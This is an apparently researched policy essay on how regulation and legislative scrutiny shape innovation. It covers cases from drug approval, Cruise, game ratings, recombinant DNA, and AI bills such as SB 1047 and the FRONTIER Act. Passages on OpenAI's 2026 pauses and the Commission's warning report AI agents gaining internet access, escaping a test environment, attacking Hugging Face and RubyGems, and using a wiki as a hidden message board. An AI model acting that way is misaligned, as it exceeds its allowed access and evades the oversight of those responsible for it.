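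*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman, is the best-known attempt to measure the result. Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a single compound that nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Drug introductions were already falling before the law, from a peak of 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman tried to separate the law's effect from this earlier fall by building a statistical model of the market without the law. In the model, companies introduce more drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors rise, and fewer when many drugs are already available. The model reproduced most of the fall before 1962 and predicted a recovery to about 41 drugs a year. The actual number was 25 a year lower on average,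 and Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

That conclusion is too strong, because the model rests on only 15 yearly observations and does not directly measure whether useful drugs were becoming harder to discover. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman's method attributes every unexplained change after 1962 to regulation. They listed other possible causes, including a shortage of promising research ideas after the discoveries of the 1950s and better safety tests that companies would have adopted anyway.

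Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, had also frightened doctors and drug companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that new drugs would have become rarer even if the FDA had done nothing.

The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, pointed out that approvals of new drugs had also fallen in England, France and Germany. This weakens Peltzman's case only somewhat, because European governments also tightened their rules after thalidomide, and many of the same companies sold drugs on both sides of the Atlantic. If American law made a drug unprofitable in the United States, a company might not develop it for Europe either. The American decline was also steeper than the British one. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

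In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon made better use of the difference between the two countries by comparing how much research spending it took to produce a new drug in each. The amount rose in both, but more in the United States, and they estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled the American cost. Another estimate from the period put the cost of developing a new drug at $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972. The two estimates do not measure exactly the same thing, but if both are roughly right, causes other than regulation must have raised the cost almost fivefold.

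The amendments probably slowed drug development, though by less than Peltzman claimed. American companies were spending more on research while producing fewer drugs, so their budgets would not have shown the slowdown. The FDA argued that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant, but expert ratings suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs had been ineffective even before the law.

Peltzman estimated that the amendments cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on drugs. His estimate leaves out any harm that safer drugs prevented, so it can't show whether the law was worth its cost. The size of the effect is also a poor guide to current AI laws, which require nothing as slow or expensive as a clinical trial.

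### Why pioneers wait longer

Medical devices provide better evidence on delays caused by not knowing what the regulator wants. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) examined approval times for high-risk devices such as pacemakers. The first company to enter a new product category spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in the approval process than the next one. The delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study* puts the added cost at $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million.

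Stern found that the novelty of a device's technology made little difference to how long the FDA took to approve it. *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014), an earlier version of the research, gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA approved the first one in 1984. Some later models with a modified design went into a new administrative category, and the first of these still took longer to approve, although the FDA already understood how defibrillators work.

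The first applicant seems to be delayed mainly by having to find out which evidence will be enough. A new drug nearly always goes through the same three phases of trials. Medical devices vary so much that the FDA can't set one standard for all of them, so the company designs a study, submits it and waits for questions, usually at least twice. Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts, thought it was close to approval in 2002. The FDA then recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million. Once a regulator has settled these questions for one company, the next can prepare the right evidence from the start.

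Published guidance appears to reduce approval delays. Stern studied nine types of device for which the FDA published its criteria after it had approved several products. Approval times for later applicants then fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Some of that fall may have happened anyway, because the FDA tends to write guidance once it has experience with a product.

Stern measured how long companies waited for approval, which delays release. Such waits could also slow development by discouraging companies from being first with a new type of device. Private companies with less than $500 million in revenue made 14% of follow-on devices but only 7% of truly new ones, according to Fierce Biotech. This is only suggestive, because small firms might avoid new categories for other reasons, such as the cost of research. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) offers stronger evidence by comparing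 device types that the FDA deregulated with those it did not. Deregulation increased both the number and the quality of new technologies, especially among small firms with little experience of regulation.

Lighter rules do not always help pioneers, though, because strict rules can also slow their imitators. *Peltzman Revisited* found that easier approval of generic drugs, which are copies of existing ones, increased competition and lowered prices but discouraged innovation.

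Because the AI Act requires no prior approval, the first company to develop a model with a new capability avoids the long exchange of questions that Acorn went through, but it still has to work out which tests would satisfy the AI Office. Later developers can read its published safety report and copy the methods that seem to have been acceptable. The Code of Practice should reduce the first company's disadvantage in the same way as the FDA's guidance, as long as the Code keeps up with new capabilities.

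### The end of Cruise

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, is probably the clearest case of an AI project that a regulator stopped and its owner later cancelled. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

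California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe enough for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, the video Cruise showed officials the day after the crash ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the complete video.

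A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video to officials in meetings, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not described the dragging aloud. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had sent the national road safety regulator a false report that omitted the dragging.

Cruise's development slowed after the suspension. The company halted its driverless cars nationwide within two days, although only California had suspended its permits. Uber, by contrast, had moved its test cars to Arizona, a more permissive state, in 2016. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. Testing resumed in 2024 with human drivers behind the wheel.

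General Motors kept funding Cruise for almost 14 months after the suspension. On 10 December 2024 it announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and move the work into driver assistance for ordinary cars. It cited the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. The company had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016 and expected the change to save over $1 billion a year.

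Two other companies help separate the effects of regulation from those of cost. Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022 without losing any permit, because its owners no longer expected a profit soon enough. Cost alone can therefore end such a project. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, operated under the same Californian rules throughout and raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, so the rules did not make robotaxis impossible.

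General Motors most likely cancelled the Cruise project because the suspension had set it back a year and greatly weakened the company's confidence in it, at a time when Cruise was already losing large sums and Waymo was moving ahead. General Motors might have cancelled it eventually anyway. The fines, about $2 million paid to federal and state authorities over the crash, had almost no effect on the decision. Losing the permits did far more damage, and Cruise might have recovered them sooner if it had told officials everything at the start.

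### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 without a legal order. On 18 August, Axios reported that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. OpenAI began a broader pause on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

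*Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes what OpenAI changed. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access and keeps using its strongest models to test whether the barriers hold. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These pauses interrupted development itself, which no AI regulator is known to have done. They also came quickly, whereas the Commission was still only asking questions four months after it gained its powers. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and a company under more commercial pressure might have resumed sooner or not paused at all.

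The law may still have had some influence. The first pause came 16 days after the Commission's powers began, and both pauses came after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI had good reason to expect investigations. There is no direct evidence that the law affected the decision to pause, and the incidents alone would explain it.

How much time OpenAI lost is also uncertain. An 11-day halt may delay the next model by less than 11 days, because researchers can analyse results or prepare experiments while the training is off. The delay could also be longer than 11 days if the new restrictions slow later training.

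### A simulation of when to slow down

A slowdown makes AI safer only if someone uses the extra time to reduce the danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built an economic model of this problem. All the results below come from simulations whose main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the quantities involved.

The simulation starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. Without regulation, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Many researchers would put that chance much lower. The laboratory doubles its computing power every six months and normally devotes 50% of it to making models more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research.

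In words, the equation for danger is:

Danger per month = (danger of running the current model + danger per step forward × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

The last term means that safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger by the same proportion. At the laboratory's normal level of effort, a month of safety research reduces all later danger by 8.3%. If safety research achieves nothing, a steady slowdown makes a catastrophe more likely, because the laboratory takes the same steps forward, with the same total danger from those steps, but spends longer running each model, which adds danger.

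Gan compares six rules:

- a ceiling on the danger per month, which makes the laboratory slow down whenever it would exceed the limit;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research;
- a pause in which all computing power serves customers;
- a pause in which the computing power normally used for capability research goes to safety research;
- a requirement to use only older models for AI research;
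- a minimum share for safety research, taken from customers, with no cut to capability research.

Gan tested the rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. Rules that moved computing power into safety research early reduced the risk most consistently. The pause with safety research lowered the probability of catastrophe by 21 to 68 percentage points, and the minimum shares for customers and safety lowered it by 15 to 71. Rules that delayed development at a late stage were less reliable. The ceiling could lower the probability by as much as 74 points, but raised it by 24 under some assumptions. The effect of requiring older models for research ranged from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise.

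Early research is effective because the first model is not very dangerous, so pausing at that stage adds little risk, and the knowledge gained makes every later model safer. In the simulation without regulation, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. By then the current model is a serious threat, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

This result could change if stronger models make much better safety researchers and early lessons become outdated. When Gan assumed that research became three times as productive and that half of the early knowledge was lost, the best time to start a 12-month pause moved from the beginning to month nine. Starting then reduced the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, slightly more than the 45 from starting at once.

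In the model, a regulator may also be unable to promise both safety and speed. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly ceiling allows. Even if the laboratory put all its computing power into safety research, reducing the danger to the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months. Gan allows 30 months in total, on the basis that a rival could overtake a laboratory that falls more than a year behind. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule could meet both the ceiling and the 30-month deadline.

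A laboratory could meet both if research were at least 69% as productive as assumed. It would spend the first year entirely on safety, then develop at the original speed while using its spare computing power for more safety research. The probability of catastrophe would be 8% at that level of productivity, but customers would get nothing for 30 months.

The same assumptions give a rough answer to the thought experiment about a sales ban. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used for it. If a worldwide sales ban led the laboratory to move the 45% of its computing power that serves customers into capability research, that research would initially run about 38% faster. This estimate leaves out the effect of lost revenue, because the model assumes that computing power keeps growing regardless of sales.

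Gan also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule and that outsiders can measure the danger, but neither is certain. Safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, even with full access, because the same experiment can serve both. A developer could meet a minimum share for safety research by relabelling work it already planned to do.

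## The effect of hearings, inquiries and pending bills

A bill can affect an AI company before it becomes law, or even if it never does. In 2026 members of Congress proposed several ways to let the government block an unsafe model, but Congress enacted none of them. Over the same months OpenAI paused some of its training, and the largest developers promised to hire outside auditors. Pressure from lawmakers may have contributed to these changes, but the incidents that caught lawmakers' attention had also alarmed the companies, their customers and their investors, which could have been enough to produce the same changes.

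### How scrutiny could change conduct

A company may adopt a safety measure in the hope that legislators will then see less need for a law. The calculation resembles the one for breaking a rule:

Act early if V < (q₁ − q₂) × L

- V is the cost of the voluntary measure.
- q₁ is the chance that the law passes if the company does nothing, and q₂ is the chance if it acts.
- L is what the law would cost the company.

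If a law would cost a company $10 million a year, and a voluntary measure would lower the law's chance of passing from 40% to 20%, the measure is worth up to $2 million a year to the company. Voluntary measures will therefore tend to be cheaper than the law, and probably weaker. Each company also has a reason to leave these measures to its rivals, because the whole industry benefits if the law fails.

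The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett tested this idea in 2000 using data on toxic chemicals released by American factories. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of new regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to release less. But members of these groups may also complain to factories directly, which could have reduced releases without any prospect of a law.

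If a company introduces a new measure to forestall a law, the measure is likely to resemble a clause in the bill and arrive before the vote. Competitors that have had no accident of their own are likely to adopt it too. If the change would have come anyway, it will probably continue at the same pace after the bill fails.

Hearings and formal questions can also embarrass a company by making it disclose what it would have kept private. If embarrassment is why the company changes its practices, the change should follow the disclosure rather than the hearing or questions, and competitors with the same undisclosed problem should change less. A company that began fixing the problem before outsiders asked about it was probably responding to the problem itself.

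A company may postpone a project until it knows what the law will require. Such a project will probably resume once legislators decide, even if they choose a strict rule, whereas a project that had run out of money would stay stopped.

Companies also bargain over the text of a bill. Successive drafts can show whether a clause changed after a company objected to it, which would be evidence that the company influenced the bill. Showing that the bargaining also changed the company's conduct would require finding a practice that the company adopted as part of the bargain and had not already planned.

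### Video game ratings

On 9 December 1993, the US senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violence in video games. Much of it concerned Mortal Kombat, a fighting game in which a player could tear out a defeated opponent's heart. The industry had no common policy on such games. Sega had introduced its own age ratings earlier that year. Its main rival, Nintendo, censored games instead, and its version of Mortal Kombat, which replaced the blood with sweat, sold fewer copies than Sega's.

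Industry representatives promised the senators a shared rating system. In February 1994 Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission, and made clear that he would drop it if the companies produced a credible system of their own. They founded a trade association in April and presented a plan to the senators in July. They launched the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in September, and the bill never came to a vote.

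Within months, the industry did what the bill would have required, and Nintendo joined a common system after refusing to use Sega's. This is strong evidence that scrutiny changed the companies' conduct. Sega's earlier ratings suggest that some games would have carried labels anyway, but rivals who disagreed about the approach would probably have taken much longer to agree on one set of labels.

Large retailers, including Walmart and Toys "R" Us, then declined to stock unrated games. The console makers required a rating and generally refused games rated for adults only. A publisher could still legally sell an unrated game, but it lost access to most of the market. In 2007, when the ESRB gave Manhunt 2 an adults-only rating, Sony and Nintendo would not allow it on their consoles. The publisher edited the game until it qualified for the next rating down, for players aged 17 and over. In the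 deterrence formula, the penalty it faced was a large loss of sales rather than a fine.

The video game hearings led to rating labels but did not make games less violent. Nintendo released Mortal Kombat II in September 1994 with the blood left in. Shops took years to enforce the ratings. In 2000, the Federal Trade Commission sent unaccompanied children to buy games rated for players 17 and older, and 85% succeeded. By 2011, after a decade of further tests and reports to Congress, the figure was 13%.

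### Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge inquiry

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the signers, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. Researchers appear to have complied. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with containment rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

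The Senate held its first hearing on the subject in April 1975, nine months after the letter, so lawmakers did not cause the moratorium. Scientists may still have hoped to keep lawmakers from intervening. At Asilomar, a panel of lawyers warned participants that they could face lawsuits if laboratory workers fell ill, and the warning reportedly helped them reach agreement.

Legislators had a more direct effect in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings on Harvard's plan for a laboratory at the second-highest level of containment. The city council asked Harvard and MIT to suspend the riskier experiments for three months, later extended the pause, and appointed a review board of local residents. In January 1977 the board recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards. The council made these recommendations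 law in February. Its ordinance also covered private companies, whereas the NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money.

The riskier experiments stopped while the council was undecided and could resume after it imposed a rule, which is consistent with scrutiny having caused the delay. The pause also disrupted research at Harvard, and the biologist Tom Maniatis moved his gene-cloning work elsewhere during the dispute.

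Biotechnology companies still came to Cambridge. Biogen opened there in the early 1980s, and Genetics Institute moved there after residents of neighbouring Somerville opposed its plans. People in the industry have often credited the ordinance, because it let companies know in advance what the city would demand. That is plausible, but Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology firms in any case, and another large cluster grew up around San Francisco. The Cambridge case suggests that a public inquiry followed by clear rules need not drive investment away, but it is weaker evidence that this process attracts investment.

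In 1977, members of Congress introduced bills to regulate recombinant DNA research. Scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines for the research in 1978, partly because of the lobbying and partly because experiments had suggested that the risks were lower than people had feared.

### SB 1047 and its successor

California's SB 1047 is clearer evidence of bargaining over a bill than of changes in how companies worked. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and barred their release if they posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that would be $10 million, ten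 times the maximum under the bill's successor, SB 53.

In July 2024 Anthropic objected to parts of California's SB 1047, including the power it would give the state to act before any harm had occurred. In August State Senator Scott Wiener dropped a planned regulatory agency from the bill and narrowed that power. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, arguing that it applied to models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them. He appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report put more weight on transparency, and SB 53 followed that approach.

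The threat of SB 1047 doesn't explain the companies' safety frameworks very well. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the bill existed. Meta published its framework in February 2025, after the veto but just before a summit in Paris. It had promised governments that it would publish one by that summit, which is a better explanation than the bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

Bargaining in the US House of Representatives has so far made an AI bill stronger. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft for comment. It would have required large developers to have safety frameworks and allowed fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have overridden (pre-empted) state laws on AI development for three years. Safety groups objected,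 and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against pre-emption in Trahan's home state.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. They had spent seven weeks revising them, narrowing the pre-emption clause and tightening the audit rules, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that they also cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours. Three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, compared with one of the four in California's SB 53.

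The FRONTIER Act came out the same week OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited a model's escape from its test environment in a statement published by Jay Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The attack gave supporters an argument, but it may not have changed the text much, since most of the revision came earlier and New York had already adopted a 72-hour deadline. Its influence is clearer in August, when Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked for new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

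The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency if the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Current AI safety law does not give the federal government this power.

In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On the 19th Trahan published an outline of a new version of the bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also add audits and disclosure for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte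 had not agreed to the changes. The bill may therefore have lost its main Republican supporter.

### The Senate talks

Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar spent much of 2026 negotiating a separate bill. It would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that the negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. A company could have challenged a block in federal court. In return, states would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks.

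Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by the end of September. On 29 September Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill without a formal vote. The bill would have given a new safety board access to each frontier model at least 45 days before release. A single objection defeats such a request, and Cruz objected, saying the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority.

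Two stronger proposals appeared in the week before 5 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's revision.

| Proposal | Power over models | Effect on state laws | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Emergency suspension by the Commerce Secretary | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | In House committee since July |
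| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Stronger state laws survive | Revised by Trahan without Obernolte's formal support |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Stronger state laws survive | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
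| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Stronger state laws survive | Introduced in the Senate by Adam Schiff |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's bill | Government can block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court | Overrides state laws on some risks | No agreed text |

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which ideas to keep or whether federal law should override state law.

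President Trump is another obstacle, having suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. A company that expects a veto has less reason to change its practices now, although it may worry about what the next president would sign.

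### Why OpenAI asked for mandatory testing

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In June 2026 it called for a binding national safety framework with mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and whistleblower protection.

The mandatory government testing that OpenAI proposed would have changed little at the company, which had agreed in 2024 to give the federal testing body access to its models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggested that the proposal reflected both concern about safety and commercial interest, since mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could keep cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. A single national framework might also spare OpenAI from following different rules in each state. The proposal is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's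 bargaining than of a change in its practices. Even so, legislators may find it easier to pass a testing requirement that a leading developer has publicly requested.

PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that by September several company leaders were asking for rules while the federal government hesitated. They do not seem to have been giving way to pressure from Congress.

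### The White House accord

AI company leaders signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill. It committed their companies to internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson praised these principles but declined to promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

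The accord in some ways resembles an attempt to forestall a law. The FRONTIER Act already included audits, and companies signed the accord whether or not their own models had attacked anyone. But Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it has no equivalent of the retailers and console makers who made the ESRB's ratings hard to ignore.

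A White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire auditors. If companies that had never used an auditor hire one by then, the hacking incidents would not fully explain the change, and the task force would deserve at least as much credit for it as Congress.

### The Commission's warning

On 11 September, after several attacks by OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Unlike the American bills, this threat was based on a law already in force. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

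The warning came during a series of revelations. Six days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On the day of the warning, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI first paused training before Regnier gave the warning. It paused again nine days after it, but this second pause also followed a new incident.

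If the Commission published OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its later questions about their incidents, outsiders could compare the date of each change with the dates of the incident, the warning and the questions. If a company made a change within days of an incident, before any official had heard about the incident, that would be evidence against the claim that scrutiny caused the change.

The content of OpenAI's changes is only weak evidence of why it made them. Cutting frontier training off from the live internet and building a system to halt output both address what went wrong in OpenAI's own tests. But the halt system also resembles the shutdown capability in a bill that Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote, so either the tests or the bill could explain it.

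A change at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, was more closely timed to hearings. Before its chief executive testified to Congress in early December, the company announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify the location of its chips. Congress was considering bills to tighten chip export controls, but Nvidia also faced allegations at the time that a major customer had helped supply restricted chips to China, so it is hard to tell how much the hearings influenced the decision.

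Scrutiny probably influenced when companies announced changes and how they presented them. The evidence that it led OpenAI to adopt its main safety measures is weak, because OpenAI had other strong reasons to adopt them. A clearer test would be whether a developer that had no publicised incident adopted an expensive measure from a pending bill.

### When scrutiny weakens the rules

Attention from lawmakers also gives companies a reason to lobby. Lobbying has weakened several laws and bills, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose sponsors cut the maximum fines before either took effect. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described industry leaders preparing for a Democratic Congress before the November elections. Companies can prepare for a new majority by improving safety, but also by hiring lobbyists, and Nvidia sought out Democratic lobbyists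 before its testimony.

Federal opposition has had a similar effect on the states. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent in 2026, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, aimed mainly at discrimination in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026 it replaced that law with a weaker one based on notices, while xAI and the US Justice Department were suing to overturn the original. No court had yet ruled on the suits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), so the threat of losing may have been enough to make Colorado weaken its law.

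Federal pre-emption could make a non-compliant project lawful without any change to the model if the federal law overrode the state duty the project was breaching and put nothing comparable in its place. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

Industry lobbyists have not always won. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In 2026 a technology trade association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

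The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in 2011 that business gets its way most easily on subjects that voters ignore. This fits the American AI bills fairly well, since companies and governors negotiated most of the cuts to SB 53 and the RAISE Act before AI became a major election issue. But in a November 2026 exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Just over two weeks later, Trahan announced that her bill would leave stronger state laws in force.

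## How legal requirements become industry standards

Most AI developers will never pay a fine under a safety law, but the law can still affect them if the practice it requires becomes an industry standard. An industry standard is something that most firms in a field do whether or not the law requires it.

An industry standard differs from a legal minimum, which is what a developer must do to avoid a violation, such as meeting New York's deadline for reporting incidents. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets the AI Act. Other practices begin without legal backing. Most leading developers published safety reports with their major models before any American law required it. Firms may find such a practice hard to drop if their business partners insist on it, as shops and console makers did with video game ratings.

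Legislators can require something that no company yet does. Economists call such a rule "technology-forcing" if compliance requires new technology. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, distinguish performance standards, which set a result and leave the method to the firm, from technology standards, which name the equipment or method. Legislators can also write into law what the leading firms already do. This binds slower firms and makes it riskier for the leaders to break their commitments, but it may leave the leaders no safer than before.

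### The Clean Air Act of 1970

The best-known technology-forcing law is the US Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) than the rules allowed for 1970 models, and set a similar target for nitrogen oxides for the 1976 model year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned the 1975 targets into limits of 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. A car had to stay within these limits for five years or 50,000 miles, and carmakers could use any technology to meet them.

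Congress had reason to think that waiting for carmakers to act would not work. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, and they settled. But Congress also let the EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year if that was essential to the public interest, the companies had tried in good faith to meet them, and the technology was still not available.

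Volvo and four American manufacturers asked for the extra year in the spring of 1972. Ford's president, Lee Iacocca, warned that the rule would shut Ford down and raise unemployment by 800,000. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused all five requests in May, and the American companies went to court.

The test results favoured the carmakers. As Judge Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, recounted, the EPA had data on 500 test vehicles, and only one had met both limits. No car had been through the full 50,000 miles. The agency therefore had to predict how the cars would perform:

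Emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The EPA used a factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, which implied that the cars would become cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would end at 0.24 grams with the EPA's factor, well within the limit, but at 0.75 grams with the Academy's, nearly twice the limit. The EPA's prediction for General Motors was even weaker, because the company had done little testing of the converter that the agency thought most effective. The agency assumed that the converter would work as well on General Motors engines as it had on other cars, mainly Fords.

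On 10 February 1973 the court sent the case back to the EPA, holding that the carmakers had offered real test data and that the agency had not shown its prediction to be reliable. It did not decide that the limits were impossible. Judge Leventhal also compared the harm each possible mistake would do. An unnecessary one-year delay would add only a little pollution, whereas a wrong refusal could put people out of work or force the government to relax the limits at the last minute. With about one in seven American jobs dependent on cars, the court was sure that no government would shut the industry down, although in theory the EPA could have done so.

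Relaxing the limit late would also have hurt the company that had prepared best. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, but emission controls made cars of that period harder to drive and less efficient. If Ford had equipped its factories for the strict limit and the government had then loosened it for a slower rival, Ford would have been selling worse cars than its competitors.

Ruckelshaus granted the extra year in April but imposed interim limits, which the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) sets out in grams per mile.

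| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limit, 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 |
| National interim limit, 1975 models | 1.5 | 15 |
| California interim limit, 1975 models | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original limit for 1975 models | 0.41 | 3.4 |

California had about 10% of national car sales. Ruckelshaus expected the state's emission limits to require a catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones, on every new passenger car sold there. Carmakers would learn to mass-produce converters for one state before they had to fit them nationwide. Ford and General Motors had proposed something similar.

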